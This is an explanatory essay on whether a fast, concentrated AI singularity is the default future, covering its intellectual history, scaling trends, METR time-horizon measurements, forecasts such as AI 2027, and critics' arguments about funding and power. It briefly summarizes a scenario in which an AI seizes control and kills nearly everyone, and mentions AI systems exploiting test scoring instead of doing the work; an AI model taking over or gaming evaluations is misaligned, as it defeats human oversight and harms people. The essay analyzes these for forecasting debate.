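# Is a Singularity the Default Future of AI? Extrapolating Trends, Money and Power

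## The claim that fast, concentrated AI progress is the default

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes so quickly that nobody living before it could predict much about life afterwards. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. Once machines can design better machines, progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers, and each generation of machines may arrive sooner than the last. In a singularity-style future, AI progress, driven mainly by AI improving AI, becomes fast enough to transform society within years, with a few companies or states in the lead.

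Many people who expect fast, concentrated AI progress present it as the default, meaning what happens if no one makes a special effort to change course. Some of them welcome it and others are trying to prevent it. Their forecasts reach people in high office, including US Vice President JD Vance, who read one of them, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Critics answer that these forecasts extrapolate today's funding and distribution of power, and that people could change both.

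### Where the idea comes from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, about technology speeding up toward "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

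Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Better designers set off an explosion only if they improve at least as fast as further improvements get harder, and Good's definition leaves that open. Good also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, which was wrong. His guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" fits today's leading AI systems.

The earliest use of "singularity" in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry for the term is a 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the moment to the center of a black hole, where understanding fails. The piece was partly a novelist's complaint that nobody could write a realistic story set a century ahead any more. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*,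 a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds three mechanisms in Vinge's paper: constantly accelerating technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The third was new, and it matters most to the claim that fast progress is the default. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. This is a claim about how rivals behave, so it could be false even if Good were right about machines. Vinge held that a singularity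 would happen if it could, but he was not certain that it could. If brains compute far more than most researchers then supposed, hardware progress might level off first, and the result would be a golden age without a singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the singularity as the steep end of a curve that began long before computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every decade. The 21st century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,500 years. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000, which hardly changes the point. Growth stays finite throughout. It looks vertical only to people with unaided brains, and Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with their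 machines. His argument, like the one the historian Henry Adams made from coal output in 1904, depends on a long trend continuing.

Fisher and Severini sort these writers by how sure they are. "Strong transformationalists", such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat a radical transformation as inevitable. "Weak" ones treat it as likely if certain conditions hold. Fisher and Severini's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose two conditions in 2009 were that present trends continue and that superintelligence proves feasible. Most current forecasters make the weak claim, though they often return to the strong one when they discuss rivals.

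### How companies build a frontier model

The singularity writers had little idea which technology would produce a singularity. Today's candidate is the large neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. The model is first trained on an enormous body of text. It predicts the next fragment, and a program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further on tasks with checkable answers and on judgments of its replies, which turns it into an assistant that can follow instructions and work through long tasks.

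How good an AI model is depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train, run or experiment on models. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, and a better algorithm gets the same result with less calculation. Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

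Scaling turned this recipe into an industry. When developers enlarge the network, the data and the compute together, prediction error falls along a smooth curve, roughly *L = A × C*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *L* is the error that better prediction can remove, *C* is compute, and *A* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10<sup>−*b*</sup>. The exponent is small, so steady gains take exponentially growing budgets. But a company can estimate the gain before it spends the money, which is rare in research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, lists this regularity among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive signal. However, the curve describes only errors in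 predicting text. Researchers learn how much useful ability each step brings only by testing the finished model.

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In November it reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of mostly software tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning across many disciplines, the best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, models had reached 94% by September,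 by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Google DeepMind said in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI models' help in building their successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

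### The expected path

The best-known argument from trends is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, so together they multiplied effective compute by about ten each year. Aschenbrenner added the gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. Aschenbrenner argued that growth of this kind had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years, so "we should expect" a jump of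 the same size by 2027, and that AGI by then was "strikingly plausible". The forecast required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines", a phrase quoted in Oscar's *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Although the growth in compute can be measured, the school levels are an analogy, and nothing guarantees that each tenfold increase in effective compute will keep producing the same gain in ability.

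*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the same future as a month-by-month story. Coding agents improve through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 they come close to automating programming at a leading American company, and China steals the model. AI then speeds up AI research, which goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, in about a year. A small committee of officials and company staff sees warning signs about the AI and votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, the AI takes control and kills nearly everyone in 2030, while if they slow down, people survive but few of them hold power. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the text for a wide audience, writes of the second case in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if developers succeed in making the AI serve human aims, "by default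 power concentrates" in a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the scenario was one of many possible futures but the one that seemed most likely to the group. Alexander called it a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. Both can be true, because the single most likely year may come well before the median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the team tried to choose the most likely course on the large points and knew that most of the details were improbable. The particular goals they gave the AI, for instance, had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance. *About Us*, a page from the group's AI Futures Project, describes April 2027 in the story as the last point that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".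 After that, governments start to consider extreme moves, so even on the team's account the default holds only until powerful people react to it.

By the time of Lifland's interview, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, though Lifland thought recent news might bring both closer. Discussing the group's next scenario, Lifland put AGI at "roughly 2030 by default, probably". That scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 as a proposal. Rodriguez and Cox, who work on the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarize Kokotajlo's aim as replacing a "breakneck race" with about a decade of slower and more open development. According to Axios, the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. So the group sees superintelligence as close to inevitable but thinks governments could change the default speed of development and concentration of control.

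*AI 2027* opens by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Sarma and colleagues report that some laboratory leaders now say one to four. Prediction markets and models built on compute trends give later dates, centered on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Nearly all of these estimates have moved earlier over time. The executives' predictions deserve attention because they know their own unreleased models, but also some skepticism because they raise money on those predictions.

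### The objection about money and power

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), published in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, attacked AI "as currently funded, constructed, and concentrated in the economy". The paper, by economists, computer scientists and social theorists, traced the concentration of power to a goal shared by OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, which was to build machines that match or surpass general human ability. It argued that a laboratory that judges a machine by how much it does alone will count it as an advance when more resources go into the machine and fewer people work around it. Very small staffs then control very large sums. Its example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Microsoft, which employed some of the paper's authors, had invested $1 billion through OpenAI in a single year, and a staff of about 150 did the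 work.

On this account, concentration follows from a goal that funders chose and could drop. "We are not locked into this trajectory," the authors wrote, and they pointed to personal computers and the internet, which grew out of efforts to help people work together. They also called the dominant approach unproductive. As a forecast of the machines' abilities, that now looks wrong, since the scores above came from the approach they criticized. Their argument that funders have a choice does not depend on that forecast, although the approach's success makes the choice harder to reverse.

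The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, carried the argument into the period of large language models. In its view, the rule that more data and compute give better models entrenched the few companies that already controlled both, and talk of imminent AGI lends their course a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company does not get there, another will. This is Vinge's third mechanism, which the institute treats as a story that serves the people who tell it. The institute also describes the US government under two presidents as the industry's "chief enabler", through investment, executive authority and a choice not to regulate. I think this is its best point against the word "default", because a course that depends on so much deliberate help is hardly what would happen without effort.

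The institute's doubts about the technology are weaker. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and it dismisses Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath as narrow tests of closed-ended questions. Models have since solved most of the problems in both. The tests are still narrow, but the much longer tasks that METR now measures are harder to dismiss.

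The two camps agree in part about where AI is heading. Alexander expects the present course to end, at best, in something that "could still fairly be described as technofeudalism", and the *AI 2040* proposal calls for spreading power across more companies and countries. Siddarth and colleagues would share this concern about concentrated power. The camps disagree about what keeps AI on its present course. Vinge, and largely the forecasters, attribute it to rivalry, which outlasts any one company or law. The critics attribute it to specific investments and policies, chosen by identifiable people and institutions, and think that different choices would produce different machines.

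The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has tried to describe some alternatives in its AI Pathways project. The phrase "the default race toward AGI", which often accompanies the project, comes from a podcast episode about it, the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). In its own announcement, the Foresight Institute makes the smaller claim that discussion dwells on a few futures, often with AGI, short timelines or central control, and that "those aren't the only possibilities". It describes two others, one built on capable tools with limited independence and one on decentralized, defensive technology. It doesn't argue there that money and power produced the dominant picture. The people it consulted included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

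## "Default", "likely" and "inevitable": the argument in steps

Scott Alexander's remark that "by default power concentrates" and the Foresight Institute's that the familiar futures "aren't the only possibilities" can both be true. Alexander was describing what happens if nobody intervenes, and the institute was describing what people could choose. Much of the dispute over a coming singularity is likewise between compatible claims. Writers use "default" for three claims of very different strength and shift from one to another.

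### Three claims in one word

A baseline claim describes what would happen under a stated assumption, usually that policies and trends stay as they are. It doesn't imply that they will. A likelihood claim takes everything into account, including how governments, investors and voters react once they see where things are heading. An inevitability claim is stronger still, because it means the outcome follows whichever realistic option people choose. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will probably kill the patient is making a baseline claim, and the warning is correct even if nearly every patient is treated and survives.

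In symbols, let *S* be a singularity-style future and *N* the condition that nobody changes course. The baseline claim is that *P*(*S* | *N*), the probability of *S* given *N*, is high. The likelihood claim concerns

*P*(*S*) = *P*(*S* | *N*) × *P*(*N*) + *P*(*S* | not *N*) × *P*(not *N*),

and the inevitability claim is that *P*(*S*) stays close to 1 under every realistic choice. Suppose the chance of *S* is 80% if nobody changes course and 20% if somebody does. If the odds of a change are even, *S* has a 50% chance. If a change has an 80% chance, *S* falls to 32%, although the baseline figure is still 80%. So two people can agree completely about the technology and disagree about whether a singularity is coming, because they expect different things of governments.

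A claim of inevitability also needs a date. In *On Inevitability*, a blog essay against the belief that superintelligence is bound to come, Borretti (2026) points out that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, so calling something inevitable says very little. Borretti proposes the term "*n*-inevitable", meaning inevitable within *n* years. Without the number, people drift from "this will happen eventually" to "we may as well build it now", which Borretti compares to reasoning that since everyone dies someday, they may as well die today. The *AI 2027* group, which reportedly thinks that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, would deny that it is 5-inevitable but come close to agreeing that it is *n*-inevitable for some larger *n*.

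### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers ran into this confusion with a scenario called RCP8.5, published in 2011 as the highest of four standard pathways for climate models. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by human emissions by 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, a fivefold rise in coal use by the end of the century and a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions. Those assumptions seemed more plausible then than they do now, because global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

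RCP8.5 represented roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines that researchers had published by then (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather 2026, *Factcheck*, Carbon Brief). That percentile ranks it among the scenarios modellers had written, which were not a sample of possible futures, so it does not imply a 10% chance of something worse. Alexander's placement of *AI 2027* at about the 80th percentile, by contrast, is a judgment about how fast events will really go.

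Some research papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the probable result of doing nothing. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters had asked colleagues to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario, reporting that it matched total past emissions to within 1% and was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. A close fit to the past is weak evidence about 2100, because scenarios with the same starting point need time to separate. Over the past decade, emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway.

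The teams designing scenarios for the next round of climate models have dropped emissions that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, call them "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Among their seven new scenarios, a medium one extends current policies and trends, and a high one assumes that governments roll back existing policies. They assign no probabilities to the seven and describe plausibility as a subjective judgment.

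Observation can't settle whether people averted RCP8.5 or it was never going to happen, because nobody can observe a world in which governments did nothing. President Trump took the scenario's retirement as an admission that it had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", mistaking a conditional statement for a prediction. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Hausfather and colleagues think that emissions were probably never going to triple, even without climate policy, and that cheap clean energy then lowered the emissions path further.

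The choice of baseline changes how much warming policy and technology appear to have prevented. The average of the published baselines leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the new medium scenario to about 2.8°C, a reduction of about 0.7°C. Measured from RCP8.5, the reduction would be 1.7°C. In the same way, almost any AI policy will seem to have prevented a disaster if it is compared with the fastest and most concentrated scenario available.

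"No change" is ambiguous for AI, as it was for emissions. It can mean that governments keep their present policies or that they have none. If the AI Now Institute is right about how much the US government helps the industry, keeping present policies includes that help, and progress without any policy might be slower and less concentrated. Forecasters who write "by default" should say which of the two they mean.

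The climate comparison explains why a single headline probability is of little use to anyone who has to make a decision. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials given a 20% forecast learn almost nothing about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the expected dates move under different levels of investment or different diplomatic arrangements. The comparison doesn't show which way AI forecasts err, since emissions fell below RCP8.5, whereas most estimates of when AI will match people have moved earlier.

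### Strong and weak forecasters

In these terms, Fisher and Severini's strong "transformationalists" make inevitability claims and their weak ones make likelihood claims. Critics of both also divide into weak and strong. Weak skeptics accept that technology can be forecast over the long run but dispute the projected curve. Theodore Modis, for example, argues that anything subject to competition eventually levels off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead, so they need not predict that a singularity won't happen.

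Fisher and Severini also think that the case for the weak claim tacitly relies on the strong one. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. Many of the experts may therefore have already believed that a singularity was coming. This is a good reason to discount those surveys, but it doesn't affect forecasts based on measured trends.

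In their view, anyone who holds that AGI is on the horizon must defend three propositions: that non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognize it, that history follows much the same process over the long run, and that technology will go on improving exponentially. The strong version requires certainty about all three. That requirement applies to Kurzweil, whose curve begins before life on Earth, but it is too strict for a forecast about the next five or ten years. A machine that does the work of a research team will change society whether or not philosophers agree to call it intelligent, and it can arrive without progress in farming or medicine speeding up as well.

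### The argument for the default

Without the cosmic history, the case for a singularity-style future as the default comes down to four premises:

1. The trends continue, both in what AI systems can do and in the compute, money and algorithms behind them.
2. AI systems take over AI research, and this turns steady growth into an intelligence explosion.
3. The resulting systems stay in the hands of a few companies or states.
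4. Nobody changes the course.

Aschenbrenner's essay relies mostly on trends continuing, and *AI 2027* relies mostly on an intelligence explosion. Alexander's remark about technology magnates and the executive branch is a claim about concentration of power. Vinge's point about rivals is the usual reason for expecting nobody to change course.

Defenders of the argument sometimes present the continuation of trends as the modest assumption and a slowdown as the bold one. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, a critique, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that the cognitive labor available from AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. They argue that for "business to go on as usual" the trends behind this growth "must effectively grind to a halt". They use business as usual to mean a world that still looks like today's, the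 reverse of its meaning in the climate debate. They are right that a person who expects calm owes an explanation, but growth could also slow without halting. Three years of twentyfold growth would multiply the labor by 8,000, while three years of threefold growth would multiply it by 27. Such a severe slowdown could leave institutions much more time to adapt.

An explosion and a concentration of power can also occur separately. *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate although their agents still need human oversight, so power concentrates without an explosion. In "The Plateau", companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest and small models spread widely. The scenarios also show that the premise about few hands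 is vague. The Centre for Future Generations, which published them, counts development as centralized when a single actor dominates. By that definition a race among three American companies is decentralized, while Siddarth and colleagues would surely call it concentrated.

The premise that nobody changes the course differs from the first three because its role depends on the claim. In a baseline claim it is an assumption that needs no defence, but in a likelihood claim it is a prediction about politics, and probably the least certain of the four premises. A writer who establishes the first three, calls the result the default and then advises readers to expect it has turned the assumption into a prediction without giving any evidence for it.

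### What happens when the premises are multiplied

If someone gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The conclusion is then unlikely, even though each step is more likely than not.

| Chance of each premise, given the earlier ones | Chance that the first three hold | Chance that all four hold |
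|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 13% |
| 70% | 34% | 24% |
| 80% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% |

Each premise must have a probability of about 84% for the whole argument to reach even odds. Anyone who calls a singularity-style future likely on these grounds alone must therefore be quite sure of every step.

The multiplication rule is a theorem, but people often apply it to bad estimates. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticizes a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2%, which is equivalent to about 52% at each stage if all six are equally likely. Trump won the nomination. One surprise can't show that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to the method. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Silver was probably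 picturing the Trump of 2015 at every stage. A Trump who had survived through March would have been a stronger candidate than Silver supposed, so the chances at the later stages should have been higher. People who know to make this adjustment still adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised.

Applying the same care to AI changes the figures, and can raise or lower them. If the trends have continued and AI has taken over AI research, a leading company's advantage might compound, so someone could reasonably raise the chance of concentration to 85%. The same events would alarm governments. If the chance that nobody changes course therefore falls to 50%, the total is 21%. If the explosion instead moves too fast for governments to respond, and that chance rises to 85%, the total is 35%.

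A singularity-style future could still arrive if one of the premises fails. A government might change the course by starting its own crash program, which would break the last premise, or a new algorithm might set off an intelligence explosion after the old trends had stalled. If the outcome has a 20% chance when a premise fails, its total probability rises from 24% to 39%. Adding such routes to an argument can also inflate the estimate, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. Ten routes with a 7% chance each give a total of 52% if they are independent, but the true figure is far lower if one obstacle would block most of them.

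Every percentage here is invented, including the 70%, so the 24% is not a forecast. A cautious person who never goes above 80% will find almost any claim improbable after splitting it into ten steps, since 0.8 to the tenth power is about 11%. The exercise is more useful for locating a disagreement. One person at 24% and another at 66% may differ slightly on every premise or enormously on one, and a single piece of evidence can bring them together only in the second case.

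### The critics' argument

Critics argue that forecasts of a singularity-style future extrapolate from the current funding of AI and distribution of power. Because people arranged both and could arrange them differently, these critics conclude that the outcome is not inevitable. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the point about human choice more generally in the newsletter Obsolete, writing that technology is "the product of deliberate human choices, motivated by myriad powerful forces". Lovely is answering people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

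The argument also has to assume that a different arrangement of funding and power is realistic and would lead to a different outcome. Vinge could have granted that today's investors and laboratories are an accident of history and still held that any others would race toward the same machine. If the critics can defend this assumption, they refute the inevitability claim. They do not refute the baseline claim, which is already conditional on present funding and power. The argument also leaves the likelihood of a singularity open, because it shows that somebody could change the course but not how likely anybody is to do so.

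A forecast can be accurate even if the people making it profit from it, though critics sometimes suggest otherwise. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifestos of existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critics of present-day harms, and examines how their competing pictures of AI shape regulation. Work like this can explain why officials believe a forecast, but whether the forecast is true depends on chips, algorithms and budgets. If the source has an interest in the forecast, that is a good reason to check the figures.

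Funding also causes progress because it buys compute, so a forecast that extends the funding trend extends one of the causes of better AI. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the inputs with predictive value because investors lose money when they are wrong. The critics fairly reply that a forecast based on investment holds only as long as investors are willing to keep investing.

Things that people could change may still be very hard to change. The world's use of fossil fuels is contingent in the critics' sense. Decades of research, subsidies and climate policy, with annual spending on the energy transition now above $2 trillion, have taken an estimated 0.7°C off expected warming, and current policies still lead to about 2.8°C. Those who said the path could change were right, but the change has been slow, expensive and partial.

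Borretti objects that the trends people cite to show that superintelligence is humanity's destiny would support other destinies equally well, such as enhanced humans or minds copied into computers, and that some of these exclude one another. This objection does not depend on who pays for AI. Forecasters have already reached different futures by extending trends. Kurzweil extended the history of accelerating technology to a future in which people merge with their machines, and one ending of *AI 2027* extends recent AI progress to a future in which the machines kill nearly everyone. The curves measure compute and test scores, not who will own the machines or what goals the machines will have. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who predicts a particular society from these trends, but weaker against the first two premises, because incompatible futures can still both involve very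 fast progress.

Borretti also asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If so few people can advance the technology, governments have few people to restrain. If AI stays in few hands, the outcome is therefore worse but also easier to prevent. How much easier depends on how well the companies can resist regulation. Borretti thinks they have little political power to do so, whereas the AI Now Institute, which is just as opposed to inevitability talk, describes companies that already have the government on their side.

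## When a past trend is evidence about the future

Forecasts of a singularity-style future start from trends. Aschenbrenner extended the growth of effective compute, and Kokotajlo and colleagues extended, among other things, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Extending a trend usually works, as when a shop orders December stock based on last December's sales. But it has also produced some very bad forecasts, so the premise that AI's trends will continue needs more support than a straight line on a graph.

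### How much a long record is worth

A trend is good evidence about the future when it has a long record, when people know what causes it, and when the cause will keep operating for as long as the forecast runs. A forecast of how many 70-year-olds a country will have in 2040 easily meets these conditions, because those people are already in their fifties and death rates change slowly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose farmer fed it every day until he wrung its neck. The chicken had a long record of being fed but didn't know why the farmer was feeding it.

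Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, who study technological change, worked out how much the length of the record matters in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), and tested the answer on cost data for 66 technologies. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the quantity of interest, such as the price of a solar panel, so that a steady percentage change becomes a straight line. Each year *y* changes by a fixed amount *μ*, called the drift, plus a random shock *n* with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*:

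*y*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a year of unusually high growth, the quantity does not tend to return to its old trend line, so the next year's growth starts from the new level.

The forecaster doesn't know *μ*, so they average the changes over the past *m* years and extend that average *τ* years ahead. The forecast can then miss for two reasons. New shocks arrive, and *τ* of them add up to a variance of *σ*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and the error grows with every year of the forecast, which contributes *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add:

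variance of the forecast error = *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Suppose *σ* is 0.5, so a typical shock multiplies or divides the quantity by about 1.65. With six years of data and a forecast four years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/6), or 1.67. The standard deviation is 1.29 in logarithms, which is a factor of *e*<sup>1.29</sup>, or about 3.6. If the forecast is 100, the outcome has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between 28 and 360, and a 95% chance of falling between 8 and 1,250.

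Using twelve years of data instead of six would cut the error factor only to 3.2, because most of the error in a four-year forecast comes from future shocks. A twelve-year forecast from six years of data has an error factor of 20, mostly from uncertainty about the drift. Farmer and Lafond also found that real shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction, which makes the errors larger.

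The formula accounts only for the kinds of variation already in the past data. It assumes that *μ* and *σ* stay the same, but a shortage, a new law or a technique reaching its limits can change *μ*. A forecaster cannot predict such a change from past data alone, however much there is, and has to know its cause.

### Curves that level off

Many things that grow exponentially are on the lower part of an S-curve. In an epidemic each patient infects several others, until most people have already had the disease. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

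*y* = *K* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>),

where *y* is now the quantity itself, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the moment when the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the formula reduces to *K* × *e*<sup>*r*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>, which is plain exponential growth. The growth rate at any moment is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*). At 5% of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 95% of its initial rate, and ordinary noise hides the difference. A quantity that will grow another twentyfold and one that will grow another thousandfold can therefore have almost the same history.

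The historian Henry Adams wrongly assumed that a past trend would continue. In 1904 he observed that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. Fisher and Severini recount that he later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His coal record covered sixty years, far longer than any record in AI. But coal output grew only about tenfold between 1900 and 2020, whereas doubling every decade would have multiplied it by about 4,000.

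Adams thought the doubling was as constant as the laws of motion, so he had no reason to ask when its cause might stop. The cause was a group of industrializing countries opening mines and building railways and steam engines. Growth slowed as they finished and oil replaced coal. Adams had no measurements of thought. AI did start to advance very quickly around 2025, but that doesn't show that his extrapolation from coal was sound.

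Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time and that the resulting "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth that never stops. Some fields do show this pattern, but people can trace it only in hindsight, and nothing guarantees that a new technology will be ready when progress in the old one slows.

In AI, successors have arrived so far. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd named four sources of progress that he expected to last through 2028: training on ever more text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers), letting models calculate for longer before they answer, and software that lets models use tools. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that all four are still working. We are in a better position than Adams was, because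 we know the causes of the progress. Whether they persist depends largely on compute, which requires money, chips and electricity.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are useless for long extrapolations because scores stop at 100%. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody can forecast how AI systems will score on tests in 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge those systems. To solve this problem, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses human working time as a common scale for easy and hard tasks.

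METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

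A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is usually several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

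### The old trend and the new one

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour in March 2025. An exponential fitted the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. An exponential never reaches infinity, and because its doubling time is constant, it shows no sign of AI speeding up its own improvement, however fast the growth. An intelligence explosion would appear as doubling times that keep shrinking. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months.

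The doubling time has shrunk at least once. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months. On the old trend, one hour in March 2025 would have doubled 2.9 times by November 2026, to about seven hours. METR's figure is 27 hours, almost four times as long.

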